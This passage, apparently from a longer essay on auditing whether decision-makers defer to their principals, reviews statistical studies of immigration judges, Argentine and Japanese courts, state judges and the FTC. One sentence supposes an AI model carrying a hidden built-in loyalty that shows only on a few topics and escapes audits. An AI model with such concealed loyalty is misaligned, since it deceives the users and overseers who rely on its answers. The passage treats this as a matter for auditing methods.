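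Trump's appointees might still have held harsher views that the law kept them from acting on. To check, the researchers looked up judges in a database that estimates political views from campaign donations, on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative). Obama's appointees averaged −0.19 and Trump's −0.42, so Trump's were slightly more liberal, if anything. This evidence is thin. Only 120 of 421 appointees appeared in the database, and former military lawyers, who tend to be more conservative, are harder to find there.

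Hausman and colleagues think career officials limited the administration's choice of judges because they screened the candidates first. Hiring under George W. Bush is a partial test of this explanation, because for a time his administration excluded career staff almost entirely. The judges it chose that way ordered removal 3.1 percentage points more often than its other appointees. After adjustment for time and place, the difference was only 0.5 points, so even openly political hiring seems to have had little effect on decisions.

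Hiring more judges had a much larger effect. Most completed cases end in removal and the courts had a backlog of over a million cases, so each new judge meant more removal orders, whatever the judge's politics. Even judges whose donations suggested they were strongly liberal ordered removal in over 68% of completed cases. Hausman and colleagues estimate that one extra judge in fiscal year 2019 produced about 348 more removal orders a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 267 to 452. An auditor who counted removal orders would therefore see a large change after a new president took office, even though the new judges were no harsher and the existing ones might be deciding cases as before.

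The two research teams agree about appointees but disagree about whether to study merits hearings alone. Looking only at merits hearings can make a judge seem more lenient when she is in fact ordering more removals. Suppose a judge has 100 cases. Under the old president, she orders removal in 20 of them at short preliminary hearings and in 40 of the 80 that reach a merits hearing, a merits rate of 50%. Under the new president, she orders removal in 40 at the preliminary stage, mostly weak cases that would have failed later, and in 25 of the remaining 60. Her merits rate has dropped to 42%, but her total removals have risen from 60 to 65.

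Merits decisions also leave out unfinished cases. Neither problem seems to have distorted Kim and Semet's finding about appointees, since the broader data showed the same result. Their finding about the sitting president has not been checked in this way, because Hausman and colleagues did not repeat that analysis.

### Categorical rulings and discretionary ones

Hausman and colleagues also studied three rulings that Sessions issued in 2018. All three bound every immigration judge, but they differed greatly in how much freedom they left judges.

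| Ruling | What Sessions decided | What judges then did | Estimated extra removal orders in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Castro-Tum*, May | Judges have no general power to close cases administratively | Closures fell from about 5% of cases to almost none | 2,900 to 5,900 |
| *A-B-*, June | Claims about domestic or gang violence will generally not qualify for asylum | Grants to Central Americans dropped suddenly | 4,300 to 6,200 |
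| *L-A-B-R-*, August | Judges may postpone a hearing only for good cause | Postponements showed no sudden change in number or length | None given |

The researchers conclude that rulings framed as firm rules change decisions immediately, while rulings that adjust a loose standard do not. Postponements did become rarer and shorter during 2018 and 2019, and *L-A-B-R-* may have contributed, but the decline was too gradual to attribute to one event.

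The sudden changes are weak evidence of deference, because a judge who stops closing cases after *Castro-Tum* is obeying the law. *L-A-B-R-* is more informative because judges could still find good cause to postpone most cases, even though Sessions had made his wishes obvious and a July 2017 management memo had already discouraged postponements. Judges eager to please him would have cut postponements quickly, but immigration judges did not. This counts against the idea that they act on any wish the Attorney General expresses, at least within a few months.

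The contrast can be read in other ways. It rests on only three rulings, which concern different things. Judges with full calendars cannot easily hold hearings sooner, even if they want to. *A-B-* was less categorical than *Castro-Tum* because the word "generally" allowed exceptions, so some of the drop in grants may reflect judges who read the ruling as a signal and refused claims they could lawfully have granted. Hausman and colleagues suggest that fear of reversal played a part. Government lawyers appealed more of the remaining grants after *A-B-*, although appeals stayed fairly rare and did not rise sharply at a clear date.

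### The October 2018 quotas

Sessions also changed how the department rated judges. From 1 October 2018, a judge had to complete 700 cases a year, with fewer than 15% sent back on appeal, to be rated satisfactory. Earlier administrations had set speed targets but had not penalized judges for missing them.

In *How the Trump Administration's Quota Policy Transformed Immigration Judging*, Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues studied 335 judges who heard cases in both the year before and the year after the quotas began. They used exact matching to pair each decision made after the quotas began with earlier decisions by the same judge in the same city, about people with the same nationality and custody status. The matched cases also had to agree on whether the person spoke English, had a lawyer and had applied for asylum. They discarded decisions without a match and fitted a logistic regression to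 the rest.

They measured two outcomes: removal orders against people who missed a hearing, known as in absentia orders, and removal orders on the merits.

| Outcome | Year before | Year after | Raw rise | Rise after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In absentia orders, share of hearings | 13.4% | 18.3% | 4.9 points | About 1 point |
| Merits removal orders, share of cases | 30.7% | 38.8% | 8.1 points | 2.2 points |

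Most of the raw rise disappears after matching, so that part probably came from changes in who appeared in court and which judges heard them. The comparison is rough for merits orders, because the raw rates seem to cover only people outside detention while the matched estimate covers everyone. Even so, using the raw figures to measure the change in judges' behaviour would overstate it several times over.

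Blasingame and colleagues translate their estimates into about 5,000 extra in absentia orders and nearly 7,000 extra merits orders in the first year. These totals are less reliable than the percentages. Their data contain about 107,000 merits decisions from after the start date, and 2.2% of that is only about 2,400. The figure of nearly 7,000 presumably comes from applying the estimate to a wider set of cases.

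The result for missed hearings is relevant to Kim and Semet's decision to exclude in absentia orders. If judges had no real choice in these cases, a quota should not have affected such orders. But judges can sometimes reschedule when a person is absent, and a judge who has to finish 700 cases has a reason not to. More people may also have missed their hearings that year. A database that records only the resulting orders cannot fully separate these two explanations, and matching on nationality and legal representation only partly helps.

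### Did lenient judges change more?

Blasingame and colleagues report that the quotas had the largest effect on judges who had been less inclined to order removal. On the merits, removal orders rose by 3.6 points among Democrats, 3.7 among women and 4.1 among judges who had never worked for an immigration agency. Republican judges showed no clear change. Removal orders rose by 10 points among Latino judges, but the sample included few of them.

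Regression to the mean can produce a pattern like this by chance. Some judges with unusually low removal rates in one year happened to draw sympathetic cases, and their rates tend to rise the next year. Suppose all 335 judges have a true removal rate of 40% in both years and decide about 330 cases each, roughly the average in the merits data before matching. Luck alone would give their yearly rates a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. If researchers split the judges at the median, the lower half would average about 37.8% in the first year and 40% in the second. These "lenient" judges would seem to have become 2.2 points harsher, which equals the average effect that Blasingame and colleagues found.

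This cannot explain their result, because they sorted judges by party registration, sex, ethnicity and career history rather than by past removal rates. Those four characteristics do not depend on which cases a judge happened to draw in 2018.

Regression to the mean is a more serious concern for a similar finding by Hausman and colleagues, who did sort judges by their earlier decisions. They reported that the drop in asylum grants after *A-B-* came mostly from judges who had granted more asylum since January 2017. Their sorting period ended when the ruling came out, so judges whose grant rates had been unusually high or low by chance would have started returning to their usual rates at the same time. But this should raise harsh judges' grant rates about as much as it lowers lenient judges' rates, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The overall rate fell sharply, so the ruling's effect is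 real, even if chance exaggerated the difference between the groups.

The exaggeration is probably small, because it shrinks when judges truly differ. If the true rates of the 335 judges had a standard deviation of 15 points, the false rise in the lower half would be about 0.4 points instead of 2.2. Kim and Semet cite researchers who predicted asylum outcomes with 80% accuracy using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality, which suggests that lasting differences between judges are large. A simpler explanation for the contrast is that judges who already refused nearly everyone had little room to refuse more.

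Some of Blasingame and colleagues' groups were more clearly lenient than others. Before the quotas, Democrats ordered removal on the merits less often than Republicans with otherwise similar records, and women less often than men. But judges with legal aid experience, whom the researchers expected to favour immigrants, ordered it more often than comparable colleagues. In cases of missed hearings, Republicans were no harsher than Democrats before the quotas. The evidence that Democrats changed more is therefore stronger than the evidence that lenient judges in general did.

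Even the difference between the parties has other possible causes. Democratic judges may work in cities where the cases changed more, in ways the database does not record. Comparing Democrats and Republicans within the same city, where cases are typically assigned at random, would be a stronger test. Slow judges also had to change most to reach 700 cases, so if more of them were Democrats, the gap could be due more to their pace than to their politics. The researchers adjusted for each judge's previous caseload but did not test whether the quotas affected slow judges more.

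### Can researchers credit the quotas?

Hausman and colleagues chose not to study the quotas because they saw no credible research design for measuring their effect. They pointed out that a government shutdown disrupted enforcement in the first year and the pandemic disrupted it in the second. During the 34 days of the shutdown, the courts completed 224 cases of people outside detention, compared with 5,456 in November 2018.

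Blasingame and colleagues' design removes some of the difficulties, because matching accounts for the replacement of judges and for recorded changes in the cases, including the shift towards detained people during the shutdown. But *Castro-Tum* and *A-B-* were decided late in the year before the quotas, so the comparison is also largely one of before and after those decisions. If a judge refused more gang-violence claims in 2019 because of *A-B-*, the extra refusals would add to the apparent effect of the quotas.

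The researchers' best evidence that something specific happened in autumn 2018 comes from comparing only the two months before 1 October with the two months after. They still found a clear rise in merits removals, although *Castro-Tum* and *A-B-* came before that window and the shutdown came after it. They ran the same comparison at a series of other dates, and none gave a larger estimate than 1 October.

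The effect disappears, however, with a window of one month on each side. Blasingame and colleagues think judges had started to adjust in September. The department had announced the plan in the spring, and Sessions urged judges over the summer to meet the goal. That is plausible, but if judges adjusted early, the start date is less useful for identifying the cause. Judges could also have been responding to *L-A-B-R-*, which came out in August, inside the two-month window.

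The estimates are also probably less certain than they look. Blasingame and colleagues clustered by matched group (cases with the same judge, city and recorded features) rather than by judge. If a judge became harsher for personal reasons, decisions in all her groups would shift together, but the calculation treats the groups as independent evidence.

Some judges left before or soon after the quotas began, and the study covers only those who stayed. If the judges who most disliked the policy were the most likely to quit, the study's estimate overstates how much the original group would have responded.

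There is good evidence that these judges ordered more removals in late 2018, and the quotas are a reasonable explanation, though not the only one. Even if the quotas caused the change, it was not necessarily deference, because they concerned speed and reversals and did not require judges to prefer removal. Kim and Semet note that people in removal proceedings generally have to prove that they deserve relief, so haste tends to hurt them. A judge who refuses an extra month to find a witness may decide the case honestly but with less evidence. The policy has then led her to the result the administration wanted, but she has not necessarily given any weight to its wishes when deciding the case.

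The limit on reversals should have mattered less. Hausman and colleagues report that people appeal only about 7% of cases, so if the department counted reversals as a share of all of a judge's decisions, few judges would have come near the 15% limit, though they may still have feared it.

The Biden administration withdrew the quotas in 2021, which in principle allows a second test. If the quotas had caused the rise, removal rates among the same judges should have fallen afterwards. But a fall would have been hard to interpret, because by then the pandemic had disrupted the courts and the new administration had changed other immigration policies.

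### Dismissals and new hires in 2025 and 2026

Researchers found little sign that the administration had picked harsher judges in Trump's first term. Hausman and colleagues warned that this might not last, because the Supreme Court was weakening the rules that kept politics out of the hiring and firing of such officials. In the second term, the administration dismissed sitting judges. According to The New York Times, the fired judges had granted asylum to 46% of applicants, those who kept their jobs to 15%, and new hires to about 6%.

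These gaps are much wider than those of the first term, but the same caution applies. New judges may hear more cases of people in detention, or sit in courts where few applicants have strong claims. The cases would have to differ greatly to explain the whole gap between 46% and 6%, but they may well explain some of it.

By June 2026 the grant rate for the whole court had fallen to 5.5%, by TRAC's count. The replacement of judges cannot easily explain a rate that low. If the judges who stayed were still granting asylum in 15% of cases and the new ones in about 6%, as the newspaper found, the court's average could come close to 5.5% only if new judges were deciding nearly every case. So unless the cases or the law had changed a great deal, the judges who stayed must have been granting asylum much less often than before.

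How much of the fall comes from replacement depends on the share of cases the fired judges had decided. Suppose it was 10%, and new hires took over exactly those cases. The court's original rate would have been 18.1%, and replacement would have lowered it to 14.1%, accounting for 4 points of the eventual 12.6-point fall. If the share was 30%, replacement would account for 12 points of an 18.8-point fall. In both examples, changes in decisions, cases and law together would account for the remaining 7 to 9 points or so. The split is only illustrative, because the newspaper's rates and TRAC's monthly figure may cover different periods. If the 15% already includes some of the decline among judges who stayed, their earlier rate was higher and more of the fall happened without replacement.

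A change in the mix of applicants is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because the decline remained after The New York Times adjusted for nationality, detention and date of entry. But the newspaper did not adjust for new legal rules or the strength of individual claims.

The Justice Department says it does not tell judges to rule for either side. Even if that is true, judges who have watched lenient colleagues lose their jobs could defer without being told to. The department's statement is also consistent with independent judges applying stricter rules. The decline that TRAC found under Biden gives some support to an explanation that does not depend on the new president, but those figures ran only to August 2025, and the court's rate was still falling after that.

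A matched comparison like the one Blasingame and colleagues made for 2018 would narrow down the possible explanations. Researchers would follow judges who heard cases both before and after January 2025, compare the same kinds of claim, and date each new ruling and each wave of dismissals separately. If the remaining judges' grant rates dropped just after colleagues in their court were fired, but not in courts without dismissals, neither the long decline under Biden nor a nationwide change in the law would explain the drop well.

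## Does deference rise and fall with the principal's power over the decision-maker?

A second family of tests checks whether deference rises and falls with the principal's power to punish or reward, as it should if decision-makers defer out of fear or hope. For example, immigration judges who saw lenient colleagues dismissed in 2025 had more to fear from the administration than before. If fear affects their rulings, those rulings should have changed even though the president stayed the same.

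Such tests work only when the decision-maker has something to gain or lose, so they suit officials with careers better than AI systems. They also miss deference that doesn't depend on the principal's power, such as when a judge follows the Attorney General out of respect for the office.

### When the next government matters more than this one

A judge whose job is insecure may worry about the next government as well as the present one. Suppose the present government has a chance p of staying in power, and its opponents take over otherwise. Whoever holds power next will punish judges who ruled against its side, at a cost S to the judge. If she rules for the present government, her expected cost is (1 − p) × S, and if she rules against it, her expected cost is p × S. Let v be how strongly she would prefer to rule for the government if her career were not at stake. She rules for it when:

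v > (1 − 2p) × S

Suppose S is 10. When the government is secure (p = 0.9), the right-hand side is −8, so she upholds a policy with v = −5 that she would otherwise strike down. If p falls to 0.3, the right-hand side rises to +4, and she strikes down a policy with v = +3 that she would otherwise uphold. In a minor case, where S is only 1, the thresholds for the same values of p are −0.8 and +0.4, so her own view nearly always decides.

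This is a simplified version of the argument in *The Logic of Strategic Defection* (Helmke 2002), a study of Argentina's Supreme Court. Helmke uses "strategic defection" to mean insecure judges turning against a government that is losing power. Argentine justices had life tenure on paper, but the military replaced the whole Court after its 1976 coup, and the elected government of Raúl Alfonsín replaced it again in 1983. His successor, Carlos Menem, enlarged the Court and soon had six appointees among its nine members. Argentine justices after the Perón era served an average of 5.6 years, compared with 16.3 for American justices.

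Helmke collected 7,562 individual votes from 932 cases, decided between 1976 and 1995, in which the state was a party or the dispute concerned a decree of the sitting government. The military and Alfonsín both weakened visibly in their last two years, and Alfonsín's approval rating fell from 42% in April 1987 to 9% before the 1989 election. Menem was heading for re-election in 1995. Helmke therefore expected justices to turn against the military and Alfonsín but stay loyal to Menem.

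| Government | Votes against it earlier in its term | Votes against it near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Military, 1976–83 | 36% on average up to 1980 | 48% in 1982, 46% in 1983 |
| Alfonsín, 1983–89 | About 37% up to 1987 | 47% in 1988 and 1989 |
| Menem, 1989–95 | 40% in 1993, its highest point | About 25% in 1994 and 1995 |

In her regressions, which give each justice a separate intercept, the estimated rise in the last two years is 20 percentage points under the military and about 9 under Alfonsín.

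She also expected justices to defect mainly in the cases that the next government would care about most. Justices voted against the military's decrees about a quarter of the time in 1981 and about half the time in 1982 and 1983. In habeas corpus cases, brought on behalf of people the military had detained or made to disappear, the share of votes against the government rose from 0% of 11 votes in 1981 to 69% of 39 votes in 1982. Both samples are small, and 11 votes on a five-member court amount to two or three cases. The evidence from Alfonsín's term is more mixed, because justices voted against his decrees 58% of the time in 1986, well before his government began to collapse.

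### Why rulings against a government can indicate dependence

If the cases are alike, an independent Argentine justice should rule against the government about as often in 1982 as in 1980, because the government's chances of survival don't affect whether a detention is lawful. An auditor who saw only the 1982 votes, however, might well have concluded that the Court was independent of the military, since people usually take rulings against a government as a sign of judicial independence.

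New appointments cannot explain the shift. Only one seat changed hands under Alfonsín, in 1985. Turnover was high under the military government, so Helmke repeated the analysis for the four justices who served both before and during that government's decline. Their rate of voting against its decrees also rose in its last two years, by 41 points.

A change in the mix of cases is harder to rule out. A desperate government might issue more unlawful decrees, and an independent court would strike down more of them. For the military years, Helmke replies that the worst human rights cases began to arrive straight after the coup, and her estimate hardly changes when she adjusts for the legal issues in each case. For the Alfonsín years, the same adjustment shrinks the effect until it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A significant effect of 6 points returns only when she merges the issues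 that had gone against the government into a single category. She chose that category after seeing the first result, so the Alfonsín evidence is much weaker than the military evidence.

The votes Helmke studied also fit several motives. The justices may have been courting the next government, as she argues, or they may have disliked the military's policies all along and felt able to vote against them only once it weakened. In both cases their earlier votes were deferential. But the justices' own opinion of each government may also have changed with the public's, in which case neither their earlier nor their later votes need have been deferential. Helmke had no separate measure of their views. The two governments that lost the justices' support were also losing the public's, while Menem was gaining it, so three governments are too few to tell whether the justices voted out of fear or because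 they shared the public's opinion.

The theory has had mixed success outside Argentina. *A Cross-National Examination of the Strategic Defection Theory* (2006), an unpublished conference paper, examined high courts in the Philippines, Venezuela, South Africa and Canada. Its preliminary results gave the theory some support in South Africa but did not fit it in the Philippines. The paper also lists obstacles to wider testing. Researchers must decide what counts as a change of regime, which cases the incoming government cares about, and whether a vote is strategic or sincere. They must also ask whether the executive is as dominant elsewhere as in Argentina. Judges have little reason to please the next president if a strong legislature would protect them, or if they cannot tell who that president will be.

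### State judges who need reappointment

American states offer a more regular source of variation, because many state judges serve fixed terms and then need someone's approval to continue. *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (Shepherd 2009) covers nearly all state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998, more than 28,000 of them by over 470 judges. In some states the governor or legislature decides whether a judge gets another term. In others voters decide, sometimes in an unopposed election where they vote only on whether to keep the judge. Judges lose about 1% of those unopposed elections, so Shepherd used the judges who face them as her comparison group.

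In civil cases with a government litigant, judges who needed a governor to reappoint them were 6 points more likely than the comparison judges to vote for the government, and judges who needed a legislature to reappoint them were 9 points more likely. These gaps are weak evidence of deference by themselves, because states that give the governor power over judges may also have laws that favour the executive, as Shepherd acknowledges. A judge who applied such laws faithfully would produce the same gap. She could not give each state or judge a separate intercept because the method of reappointment hardly ever changed during the four years. Governors reappointed judges in only four states, and legislatures did in four, so one or two unusual states could account for much of the difference.

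The timing of votes is more informative. With each year that reappointment came closer, a judge who depended on a governor became about 1.6 points more likely to vote for a government litigant, and one who depended on a legislature about 1 point more likely. Fixed differences in state law cannot easily produce such a trend within a judge's term, because the law does not become friendlier to the government as the term runs out. They could still contribute to Shepherd's estimate, because without separate intercepts it also compares judges across states. Judges in a state with short terms are always close to reappointment, so if that state's law favours the government, the estimate will overstate the effect of being close to reappointment.

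### The last term as a control

Thirty-seven states require judges to retire at an age between 70 and 75. A judge in her last term before that age does the same work under the same laws, often with the same governor, but the governor can no longer deny her another term. If she had favoured the government out of fear for her job, she should stop, but she should continue if she had favoured it out of gratitude for her appointment or because she thinks the government is usually right. The last term therefore works as a control, since it removes one motive and leaves the others mostly in place.

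Shepherd's estimates do not establish her conclusion that the effect disappears for judges who would otherwise have needed a governor's reappointment. The estimated gap falls only from 6 points to 4, and it loses statistical significance largely because the sample shrinks from 24,865 votes to 2,469. The 95% confidence interval around the 4 points runs from about −7 to +15, which includes both no effect and an effect twice as large as the original.

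For judges who would have depended on a legislature, the gap persists in the last term, at 11 points compared with 9 overall, and remains statistically significant. Shepherd attributes this to political loyalty. The gap would also persist if the laws of those four states favour the government, since mandatory retirement does not change the law. Under either explanation, fear of losing reappointment cannot be the main cause of the gap in those states.

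A last term is an imperfect control for other reasons too. These judges are older and more experienced than their colleagues, and they may keep habits from earlier terms. A judge who leaves the court at 70 may also hope for a commission seat or another post that the governor controls, so he may still have power over her.

### Votes before and after life tenure

Some federal judges lose their fear of their principals near the start of their careers rather than at retirement. The president can fill a vacancy temporarily while the Senate is in recess, and the judge gains life tenure only if the Senate later confirms her. Until then, both the president and the Senate have power over her future.

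*Judicial Independence* (Graves, Howard and Corley, 2014) compared federal appeals judges' votes during their temporary appointments with their votes in a similar period after confirmation, and found substantial differences. This design is stronger than a comparison between states because it compares each judge with herself.

A rival explanation is that new judges vote differently while they learn the job, and Graves and colleagues included a separate model to test for this. But their study covers only judges whom the Senate confirmed, so the selection of judges could still distort the results. It leaves out temporary judges who angered senators and lost their seats, and those judges may have changed their votes least.

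### Do judges who defy the government pay for it?

Researchers can also test whether the principal punishes defiance. If it does not, judges have less reason to defer. *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?* (Ramseyer and Rasmusen, 2001) examines this in Japan, where most judges join the judiciary in their late twenties and move to a new post about every three years. The Secretariat, an office that answers to the Supreme Court, chooses the posts, and the cabinet appoints the court's justices. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) governed continuously from 1955 to 1993, so it had indirect influence over every judge's career.

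Ramseyer and Rasmusen measured how much of the decade after a sensitive ruling a judge spent in prestigious administrative posts, and how much in branch offices, which judges generally dislike. They adjusted for seniority, university, failed attempts at the entrance exam for legal training, the number of published opinions, and the quality of the judge's posts before the ruling. They looked at four groups:

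- **The military:** Japan's constitution forbids armed forces, but the LDP defended the country's Self-Defense Force. Of 47 judges who ruled on the question, the five who held the force or the American bases unconstitutional had fewer prestigious posts afterwards.
- **Electoral districts:** The LDP long benefited from districts that gave rural voters extra weight. Judges who struck down national districts before 1984 spent more time in branch offices. By then the party's leaders wanted to win over the cities, and judges who struck down districts from 1984 onwards paid no visible penalty.
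- **Injunctions:** Among 130 judges who ruled on requests for injunctions in the 1960s, those who blocked actions of the national government had fewer prestigious posts. Those who blocked local governments, many of which the LDP did not control, suffered no such loss.
- **Political membership:** Judges who had belonged to a leftist lawyers' group waited about 11 months longer for their first post with personnel duties, which usually took about 22 years to reach.

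Some judges may have received bad posts because they were weak judges who wrote bad rulings. Adjusting for earlier posts addresses much of this concern, because a judge who was always weak should already have had poor posts before the ruling. The Secretariat also treated national and local injunctions differently, whereas it would have punished both if it simply disliked bold judges. The change in the treatment of districting cases also suggests that the party's interests mattered, but the Supreme Court changed its own case law in the same direction, so a Secretariat that only wanted judges to follow precedent might have behaved similarly.

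The statistical evidence is weaker than the range of topics suggests. Ramseyer and Rasmusen used one-sided tests, which test for a penalty but not a reward. Under the more common two-sided test, the results for the military, for granting national injunctions and for leftist membership would not be significant at the 5% level. The penalty for striking down districts before 1984 would still be significant, but only seven of the 89 judges in that group had struck any down.

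A penalty for defiance gives judges a motive to defer, but even measuring it perfectly would not show that any judge changed a ruling. The penalty also becomes harder to measure as it becomes more effective, because if every judge knows that defiance ruins careers, almost nobody defies, and researchers have hardly any defiant judges to study. Ramseyer and Rasmusen recognise this problem and answer that many of their cases date from the 1960s and 1970s, when judges could not yet be sure of the penalty, and that some judges will not give up a principle for a career.

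### The replies to the Japanese study

The legal scholar John Haley disputed the claim that politicians were responsible. According to *The Case for Managed Judges* (Ramseyer and Rasmusen, 2005), Haley accepts that the Secretariat manages careers and that most politically sensitive cases favoured the LDP. But he points out that politicians did not openly intervene and that the Supreme Court was free to run the lower courts as it wished. In his view, the judges' immediate principal was a conservative judicial bureaucracy, and the party may have agreed with it.

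Ramseyer and Rasmusen reply that a good butler does not wait for instructions. A prime minister who appoints people who share his views may have complete control without ever needing to intervene. The lack of instructions therefore cannot help decide between their account and Haley's.

The LDP's loss of power in 1993 offered a better test. If the party's power had kept leftist judges back, its defeat should have helped them. Ramseyer and Rasmusen found "surprisingly little change" in promotions, and judges who had allied themselves with the left continued to do worse. They now emphasise a different benefit of the system, that tightly managed judges give predictable rulings and so help people settle disputes out of court. The finding on promotions fits Haley's account at least as well as theirs. It does not refute theirs, however, because the LDP's influence over judges' careers may hardly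 have weakened. The party was back in government by 1996, and justices it had appointed could have gone on running the courts in the meantime.

*Measuring Judicial Independence Reconsidered* (2015) argues that the statistical method behind Ramseyer and Rasmusen's finding about leftist judges mishandles judges who die, retire early or are still too junior to have reached the post in question. In the 2001 study, Ramseyer and Rasmusen dropped 164 judges who left before about 20 years without reaching the post. They treated another 83, who left later without reaching it, as if they had reached it on the day they left. If a judge resigned after 23 years because she saw no prospect of promotion before year 30, her wait would be recorded as 23 years, which is too short. Ramseyer and Rasmusen note that leftist judges were somewhat overrepresented among the 83, so this error should make the leftists'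 disadvantage look smaller than it was. Their argument is reasonable for the 83, but it does not cover the 164 judges they dropped.

### Prosecutors under two presidents

Federal prosecutors in the United States work under a similar threat, because the president can dismiss the chief prosecutor of each district. They also choose which cases to bring. An auditor cannot judge their deference by how often they charge each party's politicians, because one party may hold more offices or its politicians may be more corrupt.

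Gordon (2009), in *Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public Corruption Prosecutions*, looked instead at how serious the cases were. If each suspected official's case has a strength from 0 to 100, a fair prosecutor might charge everyone above 60, while a biased one might charge the president's opponents above 40 but his allies only above 70. The cases against opponents would then be weaker on average than those against allies, and opponents' sentences should be lower. Gordon found this pattern under both Bill Clinton and George W. Bush. Because the favoured party changed with the president, a lasting difference between Democratic and Republican politicians cannot easily explain it.

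Gordon's comparison cannot show whether prosecutors were deferring to the president. Presidents usually appoint chief prosecutors from their own party, so the pattern could come from selection, with prosecutors acting on their own loyalties. To isolate the effect of the president's power, researchers would need to compare prosecutors he could still dismiss or promote with equally partisan prosecutors he could not.

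### The pattern that fear or hope should leave

If decision-makers defer out of fear of punishment or hope of reward, their decisions should move towards the principal's preferences as the date of reward or punishment approaches, and away again once the principal loses power. The shift should be largest in cases the principal cares about and among decision-makers whose careers the principal can help or harm. In the Argentine case, where the principal's successor poses the greater threat, decisions should move towards the successor's preferences instead.

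Each of these movements can have a cause other than deference when it occurs alone, but few such causes would produce all of them together. State supreme courts would be a good place to test this, because a judge seeking reappointment and a colleague in her last term often vote on the same cases. Suppose that, over the four years before reappointment, the first judge's support for the government rises by 10 points in important cases and 2 points in minor ones, while her colleague's rises by 3 points and 2 points. The estimate of deference is then (10 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 7 points. Neither case mix nor a new law can explain the 7 points, since both judges heard the same cases under the same law. The colleague's age and experience might explain them, so researchers would need many such pairs, including some in which the older judge is the one seeking reappointment.

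## Can an unchanged record prove independence?

An auditor may run all of these tests and find that the decisions did not change. An independent decision-maker would produce that record, but a completely obedient one could too. Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observations, and more observations of the same kind cannot show which is right.

### Why quiet oversight fits two theories

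By the early 1980s, many American scholars thought that federal regulators largely did as they pleased. Congress rarely held hearings on the agencies, gave their budgets and appointments little scrutiny, and often knew little about their work. The economists Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), replied that the same evidence fits a theory of tight control. Congressional committees can reward an agency through its budget, influence appointments before anyone is nominated, and keep watch informally. They can save hearings for agencies that get out of hand, as a "club behind the door". If the threat works, agencies seldom stray and Congress seldom needs a hearing. Political scientists use the term "anticipated reactions" for cases like this, where an agency adjusts to what its principal would do if displeased.

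To tell the theories apart, Weingast and Moran looked at what happened when the principal's preferences changed. They studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition laws and chooses how many cases to bring under each. They measured senators' preferences using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. These ratings alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC issues. Between 1964 and 1976, when the Senate subcommittee overseeing the FTC had higher ratings, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under older laws, such as those on fur and wool labels.

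This is reasonable evidence against complete independence, but weaker evidence of deference. Congress passed many consumer laws in those years, and an agency that enforces new laws is following directives. The public mood that favoured consumer activists in the Senate may also have influenced the commissioners directly.

After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's previous members remained, and its average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979. The FTC continued its ambitious cases until Congress held hostile hearings in 1979 and halted several of them. Weingast and Moran thought the new committee was reversing the old one's policy, and the FTC could not adjust immediately because it had many cases under way. Critics thought the FTC had been out of control until Congress finally intervened.

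Weingast and Moran's account is plausible, but it makes control hard to refute. It counts a quiet period as control because Congress didn't need to use its weapons against the agency, and an open fight as control because Congress did. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on an article by the political scientist Terry Moe, he objected that such theories assume control and then illustrate how it might work, which shows only that control is possible. An opinion piece from the think tank AIER goes further than Weingast and Moran, treating the fact that Congress never needs to use a weapon as evidence of the weapon's power. By that reasoning, no record could count against control. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating in advance how far and how soon decisions should shift after the principal's preferences change. If someone had predicted in 1977 that the FTC would change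 course within two years, the clash of 1979 would have counted against the prediction.

### How deference can leave no trace

If both principals want the same thing, the one-weight model gives a shift of zero for any w. A judge who shares their view would have decided the same way without them, so her deference hasn't yet changed any of her decisions. If she disagrees with both, she may have been deferring in every close case under each of them, and her record will be just as steady.

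An auditor therefore has to establish what each principal wanted, and pick the right principal, before drawing conclusions from an unchanged record. The full Senate's average rating fell by 8 points between 1977 and 1979, while the subcommittee's fell by 31. Someone who took the whole Senate as the FTC's principal would have expected little change.

A shift can also go undetected if the decision-maker anticipates a new principal and changes early. Suppose a judge grants 40% of applications until the election in November and 34% from the following day, because she knows who will take office. Comparing December and January with February and March, the months before and after the handover, shows no change. Starting the "before" period well ahead of the election solves this, provided the result was not obvious even earlier.

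Sensitive cases may also never reach the decision-maker under study. A government can settle a case it expects to lose, and a court president can postpone it or give it to a more reliable colleague. The remaining cases are ones nobody powerful cares about, so even a sound analysis will find that they were decided honestly. Researchers can guard against this by counting every case filed and recording who assigned each one and how long it was pending.

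### Deference in a few important cases

Principals ignore most of what their subordinates do, which lets an agency bargain for freedom in those areas. *The congressional-bureaucratic system*, an article on the agency that regulates American financial markets, quotes the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who wrote that an agency gains this freedom by "playing ball in the areas that are of concern".

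Suppose a court decides 5,000 cases under each of two governments, and 50 (1%) of each 5,000 matter to the government in power. Under the old government, the court ruled against it in 2,000 cases, including 40 of the important ones. Under the new government, the court defers in half of the important cases, which flips 25 of those 40 rulings and leaves 15 against the government, while all other results stay the same.

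| Cases | Rulings against the old government | Rulings against the new one | Shift | 95% interval for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 40.0% | 39.5% | −0.5 points | −2.4 to +1.4 |
| The 50 important ones | 80% | 30% | −50 points | −67 to −33 |

In the full record, the shift is about half the size of its standard error. By the sample-size formula given earlier, an auditor would need about 150,000 cases under each government to detect it reliably, but 50 under each are plenty if the auditor looks only at the important cases. The other cases dilute the shift, and the same dilution would hide a loyalty built into an AI model if the loyalty affected the model's answers on only a few topics.

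Auditors have to sort the cases before anyone looks at the outcomes. An auditor who knows the results will tend to remember the cases that the old government lost and the new one won as important, and can then find a large shift in the record of a wholly independent court. It is safer to write down the criteria first, such as whether ministers had spoken about the case or how much public money was at stake. People who cannot see the rulings or their dates should then apply them. They will make mistakes, but the method still works with a fair number of them. If half of the 50 cases they pick turn out not to matter to the government, the shift in the group drops to about 25 points, still fifty times the shift in the full record.

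### The constitutional courts of Hungary and Poland

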